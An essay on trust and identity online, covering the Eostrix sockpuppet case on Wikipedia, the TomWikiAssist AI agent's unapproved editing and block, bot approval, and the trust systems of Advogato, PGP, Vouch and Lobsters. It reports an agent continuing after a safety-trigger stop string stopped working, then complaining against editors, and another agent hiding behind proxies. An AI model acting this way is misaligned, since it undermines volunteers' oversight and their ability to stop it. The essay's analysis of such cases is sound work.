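On its noticeboard, the committee cited private evidence, including evidence from the checkuser tool, which lets a few trusted volunteers see technical data about an account's connections. The public has therefore had to take the finding largely on trust. Artoria2e5, Bri and colleagues (2021), in *The sockpuppet who ran for adminship and almost succeeded*, report that the decision was not unanimous. They asked Icewhiz, who would neither confirm nor deny the finding. Someone claiming to be Eostrix denied it on an outside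 discussion site, where members replied that both accounts wrote "albeit" as "all be it".

### What 123 supporters checked

Some supporters had looked closely at the candidate's work. One opened the article on the mine disaster and remembered reading it the year before. Many praised the candidate's long, careful answers on deletion policy. All this was sound evidence of competence, but it couldn't show who was behind the account or what they wanted, just as the good patches that won Jia Tan control of XZ Utils couldn't.

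Many voters also relied on other people's checks. At least twenty supporters cited the nominators as a reason, and several of them had never come across Eostrix. On the second day, one supporter was reassured that the nominators and more than 85 voters had found nothing wrong. Since some of those voters had relied on the nominators, the 123 votes represented far fewer than 123 independent checks.

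Three of the people vouching for Eostrix, Girth Summit and two of the supporters, had been appointed as checkusers on 14 October, so they were among the editors Wikipedia trusts most to catch sockpuppets. One of the two supporters, RoySmith, was particularly impressed that Eostrix had proposed a milder and better remedy than RoySmith's own in a sockpuppet case.

The only opposing voter thought Eostrix had written too few articles. A neutral voter, TrangaBellam, came closer to the problem, uneasy that a future administrator had never been in a real dispute over content. Another editor replied that the job needed bland people. That is a fair answer for most candidates, but someone returning from a ban also has good reason to avoid disputes.

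An arbitrator's persistence caught what the voters had missed. Beeblebrox, who announced the block, said the attempt would probably have succeeded if one member of the committee hadn't "doggedly pursued this for quite some time". Eostrix was already under suspicion, and the candidacy made the matter urgent. If Eostrix had been a little more careful, or that arbitrator busier, the account would probably have had its new powers by the end of the week.

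Several editors then asked for automatic checks on every candidate. Others were horrified by the loss of privacy, until someone pointed out that officials already used checkuser data to verify election results. The objectors then argued that the data wouldn't have exposed Eostrix without an earlier suspicion, and that it is of little use against people nobody suspects. They had a point about routine searches, because when nearly every candidate is honest, many matches would come from innocent people who share offices or phone networks. But a check could still help if it only prompted a closer look.

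Readers of the Signpost report disagreed about who had lost more. One estimated that, at two minutes an edit, Icewhiz had given Wikipedia more than 700 hours of free work. Another replied that only about 1,429 of the edits were unautomated changes to articles, which would have taken 48 hours, and that the community had wasted far more time identifying the account and discussing it afterwards. Agents would reduce the attacker's work further, but volunteers would still have to spend time investigating.

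A third reader thought people were overreacting, since a bad administrator wouldn't be the end of Wikipedia. Other administrators can restore a deleted page or lift an unfair block, but they can't make someone forget what was on a deleted page. Eostrix had asked for the role partly to see deleted contributions, and some deleted pages contain personal information that volunteers removed to protect people. Giving someone banned for harassment access to those pages is worrying.

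### TomWikiAssist writes about AI safety

An account called TomWikiAssist began editing in the first week of March 2026, according to *TomWikiAssist* in The Wikipedian. It wrote new articles on Constitutional AI and scalable oversight, two ideas for keeping AI systems in line with human intentions, and on Long Bets, a site for wagers about the distant future. The Wikipedian judged the Long Bets article a competent summary that could pass a casual review.

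Volunteers who check new articles recognised the style as AI-generated. On 6 March, an editor called SecretSpectre left a standard warning on the account's talk page. The account then admitted to being an AI agent built on Anthropic's Claude and added a notice to its profile. In its blog post *Being Flagged*, the agent conceded that the notice should have been there from the start (TomWikiAssist, 2026).

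Ilyas Lebleu, who edits as Chaotic Enby, blocked the account for being an unapproved bot. IBTimes UK's *Wikipedia Bans AI Agent for Spamming Articles* (2026) identifies the operator as Bryan Jacobs, chief technology officer of Covexent. ForkLog reports that Lebleu thought Wikipedia had been lucky because this agent was open about being an AI, whereas the operators of other agents would prefer to hide it.

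An editor had also posted a string of characters meant to trigger Claude's safety features and stop the agent. The Wikipedian says the string worked the first time. When the editor tried it again several days later, the agent carried on, and the editor found evidence that its operator had changed the code since the first attempt.

Blocked accounts can usually still write on their own talk page. Lebleu asked the agent on its talk page what it had been meant to do, and its answer named its supposed operator. The agent then posted a complaint about another editor's conduct. It called the string harassment, objected to the word "clanker" (an insult for robots) and described requests for its operator's identity as an attack on a private person. It asked an uninvolved editor to take the complaint further, but an administrator removed its access to the talk page.

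In *The Interrogation*, TomWikiAssist (2026) called the block "Fair" because the agent hadn't applied for approval. TomWikiAssist objected instead to editors' questions and attempts to stop the agent, and didn't mention the formal complaint. According to the post, Jacobs had set a general direction, let the agent choose articles, and didn't review edits before they appeared.

Jacobs told 404 Media that Wikipedia lacked important material and that the agent could probably do a decent job of adding it, according to Gizmodo's *AI Agent Runs the 'I'm Being Censored' Playbook After Getting Banned* (2026). He called the ban an overreaction. He also said he "might have suggested" that the agent write about the experience, so the blog posts are poor evidence of what an agent would do unprompted.

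### Accurate edits and the cost of checking them

The agent's main argument was that its edits cited verifiable sources, and that editors had barely discussed them. It said it confirmed the details of papers in academic databases and compared claims with the sources. It described its mistakes as things like a wrong year or a badly formatted citation. This argument deserves an answer, because Wikipedia normally asks readers to trust an article's sources rather than its mostly pseudonymous writers, and a correct paragraph is no less useful because a program wrote it.

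Lebleu told Adair (2026), in *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content*, that an agent "can just run wild 24 hours per day" and can do more damage than a person, even one who uses a language model. Approval gives volunteers a chance to look at a program before that happens. Some editors replied that an agent can work slowly enough to pass for a person, so a rule against bot-like editing might miss it. The Wikipedian says TomWikiAssist kept to a human pace, although the agent wrote in its own post that it had been "editing at scale".

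A citation doesn't guarantee that an edit is accurate. Wiki Education's *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing* reviewed articles from the organisation's own programmes, which train many of Wikipedia's new editors. A detector flagged 178 of 3,078 articles as AI-generated. In more than two-thirds of the flagged articles, staff found plausible sentences citing real, relevant sources that didn't contain the information, so checking that the sources exist would not reveal the error.

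Those articles came from people using chatbots, so their error rate is weak evidence of how a later agent that compares claims with sources would perform. The work of checking them is more relevant, since about half of Wiki Education's staff spent a month checking the 178 articles. An agent can produce that many in a day or so, and if its operator doesn't check them, volunteers have to. Luis Villa, who used to work for Wikimedia, spent a day talking to Wikipedia editors in April 2026 and reported that they were experiencing AI as "an outright high-volume assault" (Villa, 2026).

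The agent's argument is therefore a good reason to keep an edit that someone has checked and found accurate, but a weak reason to let the agent keep making unchecked edits. TomWikiAssist's profile said that it took responsibility for accuracy, but a program faces no consequences if its edits are wrong. Jacobs could have taken that responsibility by reading the drafts.

### The guideline of March 2026

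When Lebleu blocked the agent, Wikipedia's guideline on AI writing was less than four months old. The text Willison quoted in November 2025 said only that editors should not use language models to create new articles from scratch. That covered the agent's new articles but not its changes to existing ones.

On 20 March 2026, editors adopted a stricter guideline, proposed by Lebleu, that prohibits using language models "to generate or rewrite article content". The vote was 40 to 2, according to Maiberg's *Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content*. Editors may still ask a model to suggest small corrections to their own writing if they review the changes and the model adds no content. The other exception, described in Quartz's *Wikipedia editors ban AI-generated articles*, lets them use a model to translate articles into English if they know the original language well enough.

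The guideline covers only English Wikipedia. Tech Newsday's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated content in articles, allows limited editing use* notes that the Spanish edition had already banned AI-written articles, without the same exceptions for editing and translation. The Wikimedia Foundation, which hosts the site, leaves such rules to volunteers and told reporters that discussions about AI were continuing across language editions.

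Enforcing the rule requires recognising AI text that nobody has disclosed. *WETBench* (2025) tested detection software on typical Wikipedia writing tasks. Detectors trained for the job averaged 78% accuracy and those without such training 58%, compared with about 50% for guessing. People who use language models heavily can do better. In research cited by Wikipedia's guide to signs of AI writing, they judged about 90% of articles correctly, and the guide warns that an expert who tags ten pages has probably tagged one wrongly.

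That warning may be too mild. It holds if about half of the articles an expert checks are AI-written, but as with Reddit's Rules Hub, a larger share of tags are wrong when most of the material is fine. If only 5% of the articles were AI-written, about two-thirds of the expert's tags would be wrong. The real figure should be lower because patrollers mostly examine pages that already look suspicious. Even so, a tag is a better reason to ask the writer a question than to block the account.

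Editors had relied heavily on TomWikiAssist's frankness, which a second suspected agent did not share. On 19 March, editors reported an account called HermeneuticMind, which was making AI-generated edits to a range of articles and ignoring warnings. It connected through residential proxies, which make traffic appear to come from ordinary homes. The account stopped editing and was blocked without ever explaining itself, and the editors had no operator to hold responsible.

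### Bot approval as a model for agents

Jacobs would have had trouble getting TomWikiAssist approved even before the new guideline, because "Add important things that are missing" is too vague a task for anyone to test. One part of the agent's routine, checking the identifiers of academic papers against a public database, would have made a much better application. A bot that did this and reported mismatches would have a narrow task, and reviewers could easily see whether it was working.

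The main attraction of bot approval is that the group only has to decide whether a particular program should do a particular job, not whether the applicant is a good member of the community. A new job needs a new request. The separate account also prevents the bot from borrowing a person's reputation, because its edits don't appear under the name of someone readers already trust.

However, reviewers learn less from a trial of an agent than from a trial of a conventional bot. Suppose an agent makes 50 trial edits and reviewers find no errors. Its true error rate could be nearly 6%, since an agent with that rate would have a 5% chance of a clean trial (0.942⁵⁰ ≈ 0.05). At that rate, it would make almost 600 errors in 10,000 edits. To rule out an error rate above 1% with the same confidence, reviewers would need about 300 clean edits, and for article text they would have to read the source behind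 each one.

The same arithmetic applies to an ordinary bot, but its operator can publish the code, and its errors tend to follow a pattern, so they are easy to find and undo. An agent's errors may have little in common. The calculation also assumes that later edits resemble those in the trial, which is no longer true if the agent picks harder articles or the operator switches to another model. Approval for an agent should therefore lapse when its model or instructions change, and volunteers should keep checking a random sample of its work.

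Naming a bot's operator is a weak safeguard because the name can be a Wikipedia username. An operator with years of good edits has something to lose, which is usually enough for a bot that fixes links. But Eostrix also had two years of good edits and could have used that record to get a bot approved. For a task that includes oversight power, such as removing other people's edits, the group would need stronger evidence of the operator's identity than a long edit history.

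Wikipedia's shut-off works well because it doesn't need the operator's cooperation. A blocked account can't edit, however the agent is coded, while the string aimed at Claude apparently stopped working once the operator changed the code. The block also doesn't affect the operator's personal account, so an administrator can stop a faulty bot without accusing anyone of misconduct. However, a block doesn't prevent an operator from opening another account.

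All of this applies only to operators who ask for approval. Many will ask if the process is quick and Wikipedia wants the task done, because an approved bot can work openly. But the guideline rules out AI-written article text, so operators who want an agent to write articles cannot get approval. They can do it only by hiding the agent, as the operator of HermeneuticMind seems to have tried to do.

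## Webs of trust: Advogato, PGP and Vouch

Many of the editors who supported Eostrix on Wikipedia relied on the nominators' judgement, but the vote count didn't show this. A web of trust makes such reliance explicit, because members publicly state whom they vouch for.

In 1999, the programmer Raph Levien launched Advogato, a website whose web of trust mathematically limited how many fake accounts an attacker could get accepted. The email-encryption program PGP already had a looser web of trust, which only showed who owned each key. Vouch, released in February 2026, gives open-source projects a simple web of trust to help them handle the large number of AI-written pull requests. Advogato and PGP both had mathematical flaws, but people's reasons for vouching caused more trouble. AI agents add a new reason, because an agent that does good work may deserve to be vouched for.

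### How Advogato decided whom to accept

Advogato was a message board for free-software developers, who could certify one another as Apprentice, Journeyer or Master. Levien's draft doctoral thesis, *Attack Resistant Trust Metrics* (2004), explains that only accounts the site's calculation accepted could post articles and comments or edit project information. These privileges are modest, but deciding who gets them is an oversight power, which Advogato shared among its members.

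The simplest rule would be to accept everyone connected to a trusted person by a chain of certificates. Levien calls this the weakest possible method, because an attacker who gets one certificate from anyone in the chain can certify a thousand fakes. Requiring several certificates per account doesn't help much. If a genuine member gets in with three certificates, an attacker who takes over those three certifiers' accounts can use them to certify any number of fakes that look exactly like the genuine member.

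Levien's solution was to judge all accounts together and make them share a limited supply of trust. *Advogato's Trust Metric concept* (2007), a blog post that reprints the site's explanation from February 2000, gives the steps:

1. The calculation starts from a *seed*, an artificial starting point linked to a few hand-picked accounts. At the time these were raph, miguel, federico and alan.
2. The software finds the shortest route from the seed to every other account and counts the steps. The four hand-picked accounts are one step away.
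3. Each account gets a capacity, which shrinks with distance from the seed.
4. Trust flows from the seed along the certificates. An account that receives any trust keeps one unit and can pass on the rest, up to its capacity minus one.
5. The software finds the flow that reaches the most accounts, and accepts every account that kept a unit.

Step 5 is a *maximum-flow* calculation, which engineers use to work out how much water a network of pipes can carry. Advogato ran it once for each level. Only Master certificates counted towards becoming a Master, while certificates of any level counted towards becoming an Apprentice.

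| Steps from the seed | Capacity | Most fakes one misled member can let in |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | 200 | 199 |
| 3 | 50 | 49 |
| 4 | 12 | 11 |
| 5 | 4 | 3 |
| 6 | 2 | 1 |
| 7 or more | 1 | 0 |

Suppose Ana is five steps from the seed and certifies an attacker's account. Ana's account has a capacity of 4, so it keeps one unit of trust and can pass on three. Even if the attacker has a thousand accounts that all certify one another, any trust that reaches them has to come through Ana, so the software accepts at most three of them. The same limit would apply if a thief stole Ana's password and issued 500 certificates.

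Levien's general proof divides accounts into good, bad and "confused". The attacker controls the bad ones. Confused accounts belong to honest members who have certified at least one bad account, as Ana did. Since good members certify only good or confused ones, trust can reach the bad accounts only through confused members:

fakes accepted ≤ the sum of (capacity − 1) over all confused members.

The formula does not include the number of fakes the attacker creates. The seed had a capacity of 800, so at those settings the software could accept at most 799 accounts at any level, honest or fake.

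### Why somebody has to choose a starting point

*A comparison of two trust metrics* (Ruderman, 2004), a student paper, explains why the hand-picked seed is necessary. Without one, an attacker could copy the whole network by creating a fake for every real account and certificate, and a calculation based only on the pattern of links could not distinguish the copy from the original. The seed still looks undemocratic, and Levien admitted to some concern about it.

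In *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms*, Cheng and Friedman (2005) generalised this by proving that, on a fixed network, no symmetric measure of reputation can resist a member who creates extra accounts. The computer scientist Traupman explains that a measure is symmetric if relabelling the accounts leaves the scores unchanged. Reddit's karma is roughly symmetric, because an upvote counts no matter who casts it. Measures that start from a particular account are not symmetric, and Cheng and Friedman give conditions under which those calculated from paths or flows resist extra accounts.

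Maximum flow from a chosen starting point meets the basic requirement because trust can't grow as it passes between accounts. A fake that gets all its trust through its owner can't score higher than the owner. But this guarantee is limited because Cheng and Friedman's definitions compare accounts one at a time, as Stannat, Ileri and colleagues (2021) point out in *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems*. If the software calculates each account's flow separately, fifty fakes might each score as well as their owner. Advogato avoided this by making all the accounts draw on the same supply of trust.

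The result also assumes that the links stay the same, so it doesn't cover someone like Jia Tan, who earned genuine approval and later abused it.

### A gap in the proof

Ruderman found a way people could misapply Levien's formula. Capacity depends on distance from the seed, and an attacker can change the distances.

In Ruderman's example, which uses different capacities from Advogato's, the attacker persuades one important member, with a capacity of 400, and 400 minor members, each with a capacity of 1, to certify fakes. The minor members can't pass on any trust, so the limit would be 399 fakes if their capacities stayed the same. But the attacker can use a fake certified by the important member to certify all 400 minor members, which puts them two steps from the important member and raises their capacity from 1 to 25. The limit then becomes 400 × 24 + 399, or 9,999 fakes.

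The attacker would reach that number only if enough trust flowed to the minor members by other routes. On Advogato, an attacker could never have reached it because only 799 units left the seed, but might have taken a large share of those. In a comment on Ruderman's blog post about the flaw, *The Advogato trust metric is not attack-resistant*, a reader suggested that the proof would hold if attackers could get honest members to certify fakes but not each other. Ruderman replied that a fake could provide the missing link between honest members, and the reader agreed.

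Ruderman also questioned the idea that members close to the seed are harder to fool. On Advogato, a member four steps from the seed could let in 11 fakes, while a member five steps away could let in only three, but there was little reason to think that the closer member was so much more careful.

### The fake Richard Stallman

None of this seems to have harmed Advogato much. After about 18 months, it had more than 1,000 active accounts and, according to Levien, very little spam or trolling, which he called strong anecdotal evidence that the method worked. But it is hard to know how many attackers had tried, and a message board for programmers may not have been worth much effort to attack.

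The members' own certificates were less reassuring. Someone had registered a fake account as "rms", the initials used by Richard Stallman, founder of the free software movement. By December 2004, 288 users had certified it as a Master, and only three accounts had more Master certificates. One of the 288 had written that the account probably wasn't Stallman's, but that the real Stallman deserved the credit.

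This undermined Levien's guarantee more than Ruderman's attack did. If those 288 members had an average capacity of only 4, the formula would allow 288 × 3, or 864 fakes, more than the 799 accounts that Advogato could accept in total. The owner of "rms" could have certified many others, though Ruderman doesn't report that this happened.

People had other reasons to certify carelessly. Certificates were public, so members might feel pressure to call a friend a Master when Apprentice would have been fairer. The site also used certificates to choose which diaries to show each reader, which gave people a reason to certify entertaining writers whether or not they could program. Levien's book chapter *Attack-Resistant Trust Metrics* (2009) concludes that Advogato's methods met their goals but that their assumptions have to match how people use the site.

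### When the attacker's accounts do good work

Levien's formula gives useful protection if few honest members certify the attacker's accounts. That was a reasonable assumption in 2000, because winning a Master certificate from a stranger took either real programming work or convincing deception, and few people could do much of either under several names.

An operator with thirty agents could have each of them fix bugs and answer questions for a few months. Members who then certified any of the agents as competent would be right, but the formula would count them as confused because all thirty accounts belong to one party. Each such member with a capacity of 4 would raise the limit by three, so a hundred of them would raise it to 300. Ten members only three steps from the seed would raise it to 490.

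The supply of trust is fixed, so when places are scarce, agents with many certificates could push out honest people at the edge of the network who have only one or two. Levien notes that adding certificates never reduces the number of accepted accounts, but it can change which ones the software accepts.

A larger seed or smaller capacities would not fix this, because either would affect agents and newcomers alike. For the thirty accounts to share one place, Advogato would have needed data showing that they had one operator, and certificates about the quality of someone's code don't include that.

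### What a PGP signature attests

PGP's web of trust helps users verify whom a public key belongs to. To send someone an encrypted email, a PGP user needs that person's public key, but anyone can create a key and put another person's name on it. Users therefore check one another's identities, often in person, and sign one another's keys. If Ana has signed Ben's key and Ben has signed Carla's, Ana has some reason to believe that Carla's key is genuine, even if they have never met.

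People often take these signatures to mean more than they do. In 2011, a member of a mailing list for GnuPG, the main free version of PGP, used the word "vouch" for signing a key. Gillmor (2011), in *Do not conflate key+userID certification with "vouching"*, replied that a signature certifies only who someone is and that the key is theirs. The signer may still think the person is dishonest or a terrible engineer. Gillmor argued that mixing in judgements of character would make people sign less often, which would make it harder to establish who anyone was.

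A genuine PGP signature doesn't show that software is safe. Jia Tan signed the backdoored releases of XZ Utils with a PGP key, and the signatures were genuine, but they showed only that the files came from the holder of that key. An agent can hold a key too. A signature that reliably tied the agent to its operator would help anyone who needed to know whom to hold responsible, but it wouldn't show that the agent's code was safe.

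Walfield (2022) points out in the draft standard *OpenPGP Web of Trust* that PGP and GnuPG interpret the web differently, that neither documents its rules, and that the common standard doesn't set any. Two people with the same signatures could therefore get different answers about whether a key was genuine. The draft also describes another program, Sequoia, which treats the question as a maximum-flow problem, much as Levien did.

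PGP had larger problems that better calculations would not have solved. Few people outside technical circles ever used it, so two strangers often had no chain of signatures between them. Many keys also went stale when their owners changed email addresses or lost the private half. Anyone who lost the private half without having prepared a cancellation in advance couldn't withdraw the old key, and other people's signatures remained on it. According to the abstract of a conference talk, InfoconDB's *Breaking Down the Web of Trust*, many people still didn't understand the basic concept of trust despite key-signing parties and extensive tutorials.

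In June 2019, attackers damaged PGP's web of trust by attaching tens of thousands of junk signatures to the keys of two well-known PGP developers, including Gillmor. PGP users shared keys through public servers that accepted signatures from anyone and never deleted any. Importing one of the spammed keys could make GnuPG unusably slow. GnuPG's developers then changed the program to ignore other people's signatures from key servers by default, which made the spam harmless but also cut off the main public source of honest signatures. The attack worked even though nobody trusted the junk signatures, so no trust calculation could have stopped it. The servers needed to limit who could add to another person's record.

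### Trusting a friend's friend

A more basic objection is that trust doesn't pass from one person to the next. neilbrown (2025), in *Six degrees of separation*, a comment on the Linux news site LWN, gives the example of trusting one friend's opinion on food, another's on music and a third's judgement of character. At most, the last of these is a weak reason to trust that friend's friends.

PGP partly accommodates this by offering "trust signatures" in addition to ordinary ones. A trust signature states that the signer is willing to rely on someone's signatures of other people's keys. Gillmor wrote that very few people issued them. Advogato used a single certificate for both purposes, so a member who called someone a Master programmer also gave that person influence over who else got in. Shrinking capacities limit the damage, since a friend of a friend of a friend has little influence, but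 the drop from 50 to 12 to 4 was a setting in the program, and nobody had measured how fast trust really fades.

Instead, neilbrown proposes analysing and testing all code on the assumption that it has bugs, no matter who wrote it. That would be better than any web of trust if maintainers had the time, but they look for ways to filter contributors because they don't. Even careful testing of the visible code might have missed the XZ backdoor. A chain of acquaintances is probably good enough for deciding whose pull request to read first, where a mistake wastes half an hour, but it is poor evidence for giving someone merge rights.

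### Vouch: a file of names

Mitchell Hashimoto (mitchellh on GitHub), who created the terminal program Ghostty, published Vouch on 5 February 2026. Within a single project, Vouch avoids the problem of chains almost completely. The project keeps a public text file with one username per line. A plain name means someone has vouched for that user, and a minus sign in front means someone has *denounced* them, with an optional reason. The documentation, *Vouch* (mitchellh, 2026), gives "Submitted AI slop" as an example of a reason.

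By default, only people who already have a role in the project can add to the file, usually by commenting on an issue. The lowest of these roles lets someone sort issues but not change code. An update later in February let projects keep a second file listing people who can vouch, whatever their role. Being vouched for does not in itself give a user the right to vouch for others, so an attacker's account that gets in by misleading a maintainer can't then vouch for more accounts.

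Each project decides what unvouched users can't do. Hashimoto wrote, "I'm not the value police for the world" (quoted in Willison's *Vouch*, 2026). A strict project can automatically close unvouched users' pull requests, issues or both. A more relaxed one can let in everybody except those it has denounced.

Getting onto the list is supposed to be easy. It's FOSS's *Mitchell Hashimoto Launches 'Vouch' to Fight AI Slop in Open Source Ecosystem* quotes Hashimoto's advice to introduce yourself in an issue and say how you would like to contribute. Someone with merge rights still has to review the code, so anyone who talks their way onto the list gains only the chance to submit it.

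An introduction is weak evidence, because a language model can write a friendly one in seconds. Kai Gritun, the agent that approached 95 projects in two weeks, emailed one maintainer an introduction that included its credentials. Vouch would still have slowed it down. Before submitting code to 95 strict projects, it would have needed replies from 95 maintainers, and some of those maintainers might have asked questions. Denouncing a user has little effect if they can return under a new name and write another introduction.

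The check also exempts bots, which appears to mean accounts registered with GitHub as bots, such as those that update a project's dependencies. An operator who openly registered an agent as a bot might therefore avoid a check that applies to people and to agents posing as people. A project that wants to screen agents would need a separate rule for them.

### Borrowing another project's list

Projects can set Vouch to read one another's lists. The documentation calls the result a web of trust, in which projects can accept a contributor whom another project already trusts without any further check. This saves regular contributors from introducing themselves repeatedly. It also brings back the problem of chains of trust, since a maintainer who imports a list relies on the judgement of people who may have different standards.

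Vouch has no equivalent of Advogato's capacities. Suppose twenty projects import each other's lists, and one of them vouches for anyone who introduces themselves. An operator who gets fifty accounts vouched there can submit pull requests from all fifty to the other nineteen, so the most careless project sets the entry standard for all twenty. Levien described this weakness in the simplest trust metric, which accepts anyone who is connected. A project could protect itself by importing only a few lists from maintainers it knows, or by requiring vouches from two projects with different maintainers.

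Importing denunciations can also harm contributors. The study by Raskin and colleagues found that maintainers who label contributions as AI slop often have to guess. If one of them denounces a beginner by mistake, every project that imports the list could shut that beginner out. Vouch leaves the rules for appeals to each project, and maintainers who import the list may not know why someone is on it.

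Mozilla had tried vouching on a larger scale for its members' directory, Mozillians.org. Vouched members could see profiles that the public couldn't, and any of them could vouch for anyone else. Mozilla later proposed requiring a short description of how the new member contributed, to make vouching more meaningful. It also proposed that members need vouches from three people before vouching for others. That would have slowed an attacker only briefly, because an account with three honest vouches could then have vouched for any number of fake accounts, unless Mozilla also limited how many people each member could vouch for.

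### A score made out of vouches

Because Vouch files are public, anyone can collect them. Within weeks of the launch, a developer called rosslazer announced vouchbook.dev in a *Show HN* post on the forum Hacker News. The website searches GitHub for Vouch files and calculates a score for each user. A vouch counts for more if it comes from a project with many stars, which are bookmarks that GitHub users give to projects they like. The next step was to let Vouch use the scores to approve contributors automatically.

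A vouch in Hashimoto's system means that one project's maintainers are willing to look at someone's code, perhaps because they know the person or have read a nice introduction. The score drops those details and leaves a number that maintainers elsewhere could use in place of their own judgement. People have little reason to farm a vouch that works only in a small project, but a score that opened hundreds of projects at once would be worth collecting, and perhaps selling.

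A commenter on the post pointed out that someone could create many projects, vouch for themselves in all of them and arrange for fake stars. The index has no trusted starting point, so it seems to be the kind of symmetric measure that Cheng and Friedman showed is vulnerable. The commenter added that a small fix in a famous project would count for more than a lot of work in an obscure one, which would draw contributors away from the projects that most need them.

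The commenter preferred an alternative like PageRank, Google's original method of ranking web pages. In PageRank, a hypothetical reader starts on a page from a chosen set, follows links at random, and stops at each page with probability p. A page's score is the chance that the reader stops there. Ruderman proved that if the starting set contains none of an attacker's pages, those pages together can score at most 1/p − 1 times what the misled pages scored before the attack. With p at 0.15, the value in the original PageRank paper, the limit is about 5.7 times, so if the misled projects held 1% of the total score, the attacker could get up to about 5.7%, however many fakes there were.

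This would stop self-made projects from counting for much, provided that someone picked a sensible starting set. It would do less about agents that earn vouches honestly. The commenter wanted to rank people by the diversity of projects that had vouched for them, which is the easiest thing for agents to achieve. If one in ten of the 95 projects that Kai Gritun approached had vouched for the agent, it would have had nine or ten vouches after two weeks, while a person who had looked after two projects for ten years might have had two.

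The developer liked the PageRank idea but said the simple formula was enough for now because so few projects used Vouch. The index hadn't yet approved anyone, so the danger was still hypothetical. But the index took very little work to build, and maintainers can prevent such an index only by keeping their lists private.

### Early results and the cost to newcomers

Vouch had 3,024 stars on GitHub by 16 February, eleven days after its release, though people can star a project without using it. Later that month, Hashimoto, posting as mitchellh, wrote that more projects were adopting Vouch successfully and that he was hearing of "positive results", but he gave no numbers. Members of the community around Plone, a system for building websites, discussed Vouch in stevepiercy's *Vouch GitHub Action to handle AI slop and low-quality comments and PRs*. One suggested starting with the documentation,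 but nobody reported trying Vouch.

A useful test would measure the same project before and after it adopted Vouch, counting the bad pull requests it received, the good ones it lost, and the time maintainers spent on introductions. Hashimoto's reports don't include this comparison. Even a sharp fall in unwanted pull requests would be hard to interpret, because GitHub introduced its own controls during 2026. The February option to accept pull requests only from collaborators keeps out more people than Vouch does, and the bypass list for the June limits also lets maintainers make exceptions for outsiders they know.

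Vouch burdens newcomers mainly by making them wait. Someone who finds a bug and already has a fix must first write an introduction, then hope that a busy maintainer answers. If the introduction takes ten minutes, getting permission takes ten minutes for a person who sends one fix, but only 12 seconds per fix for a person who sends fifty. An operator whose agent writes the introduction spends almost no time on it. The burden is heaviest on people who would have contributed once and left, and they were already losing ground in 2025, according to a study of merge rates by Afroz and colleagues.

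The introduction is still a smaller burden than a ban on outsiders, and Hashimoto has kept it light on purpose. A more demanding one would deter more people without doing much to stop agents. Maintainers could learn more from a short conversation about the proposed fix, especially with someone who has used the software and can describe what went wrong, but this would use some of the time that Vouch is supposed to save. They also have little reason to be strict, because a maintainer who vouches for the wrong account normally loses only the time it takes to remove it.

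## Lobsters: answering for the people you invite

Lobsters, a site where programmers share and discuss links about computing, tries to create greater consequences for vouching for the wrong person. People can join only if a member invites them, and a public invite tree shows who invited whom.

Joshua Stein launched Lobsters in July 2012, three weeks after being banned from Hacker News, a much larger technology forum, over a complaint about moderation. Peter Bhat Harkins, who posts as pushcx, now runs the site. In *Streaming*, notes from December 2025, pushcx says Lobsters requires invitations because of "huge spam, every week, forever".

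### What an invitation gives, and what the tree shows

All members' votes count equally, and moderators can move a story up or down the page only by voting like everyone else. According to Mazurek's *Lobste.rs*, a guide to the site's rules by the founder of a forum-monitoring company, new accounts spend their first 70 days unable to invite anyone, flag posts, suggest changes to titles or tags, resubmit links, use certain tags, or link to a website that nobody has submitted before. Voting isn't among these restrictions, so newcomers apparently have a small share in oversight from their first day. Lobsters relies on the inviter's judgement where Stack Overflow would first require points.

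Each member's profile names their inviter, so anyone can look up whether two troublesome accounts are connected. Unlike Reddit, Lobsters rejects shadowbans. The site publishes a log of moderators' actions, and a banned member's profile shows who banned them and why.

The risk to an inviter is less clear. Mazurek writes that the tree makes careless inviting visible without making inviters responsible for every bad comment forever. Moderators can take away a member's right to invite. In March 2026, pushcx planned to notify inviters when moderators deleted an invitee's story or comment, according to *My Accomplishment as a Programmer Is Learning to Copy and Paste* (pushcx, 2026), the transcript of a live programming session. The aim was to turn invitations into a kind of mentorship, in which inviters teach newcomers the site's customs. pushcx thought the only way to give inviters more responsibility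 was to tell them what the site expected.

Until then, inviters had little information about how their invitees behaved. A feature request from the same month, *Comments of people you've invited* (2026), complained that it was hard to tell whether one was inviting well-behaved people.

### A start-up's two accounts

In June 2026, a Lobsters account published a post about a security flaw in the site. An outside commenter said that the poster had ignored the instructions for reporting flaws, used the flaw to collect members' personal data, and threatened to publish it. Lobsters banned the account and gave the reason as "Irresponsible disclosure and threatening users privacy to advertise a startup."

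In a comment on the post, pushcx noted that the account had done nothing else on the site. Its inviter, possibly the poster's employer, had used their own account only to promote an AI security scanner. pushcx then announced "some user and domain bans". The plural suggests that the inviter was also banned, but pushcx didn't say who was.

If the inviter did lose the account, it was probably for the advertising, since pushcx criticised the inviter's own conduct and didn't mention a duty to choose invitees carefully. The case is weak evidence that Lobsters punishes people for bad invitations, but better evidence that the invitation tree helps moderators investigate, because checking the poster's profile led to a second account with the same commercial purpose. In the XZ attack, by contrast, no public record connected Jia Tan to the accounts that pressed for a new maintainer, although Jia Tan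 benefited from that pressure.

The tree did poorly as a deterrent here, since the risk of being linked to the poster didn't prevent the invitation. Under the 70-day rule, the inviter must have been a member for more than two months. The comment from pushcx mentions no action against whoever invited the inviter.

### When an inviter has reason to be careful

A member thinking about inviting a doubtful stranger will hold back only if

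chance of blame × loss if blamed > gain from inviting.

The chance of blame is the chance that the stranger misbehaves, multiplied by the chance that moderators then hold the inviter responsible. If 30% of such strangers misbehave and moderators act against the inviter in half of those cases, the chance of blame is 15%. The table applies the rule to four inviters, using only invented figures.

| Inviter | Chance of blame | Loss if blamed | Expected loss | Gain from inviting | Invites the stranger? |
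|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active member for ten years | 15% | $500 | $75 | $5 (doing a favour) | No |
| Member who no longer visits | 15% | $5 | $0.75 | $5 (doing a favour) | Yes |
| Seller using a cheap account | 60% | $20 | $12 | $30 (the price) | Yes |
| Operator whose agent invites another agent | 60% | $10 | $6 | $30 (one more vote) | Yes |

The threat works on active members because they value their accounts. An agent has nothing of its own to lose, so the threat's effect depends on how hard it would be for the operator to replace the account. Lobsters makes this somewhat harder because a banned operator needs another invitation, whereas on an open forum they could just register again. But an operator with other accounts in the invitation tree already has a way back in.

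Selling invitations also weakens the threat of a ban, even for members with valuable accounts, because they can lose an account only once. A member whose account is worth $500 can sell 17 invitations at $30 each and make $510, which is more than they would lose if banned. To prevent this, moderators would have to notice the sales sooner or limit how many people each member can invite.

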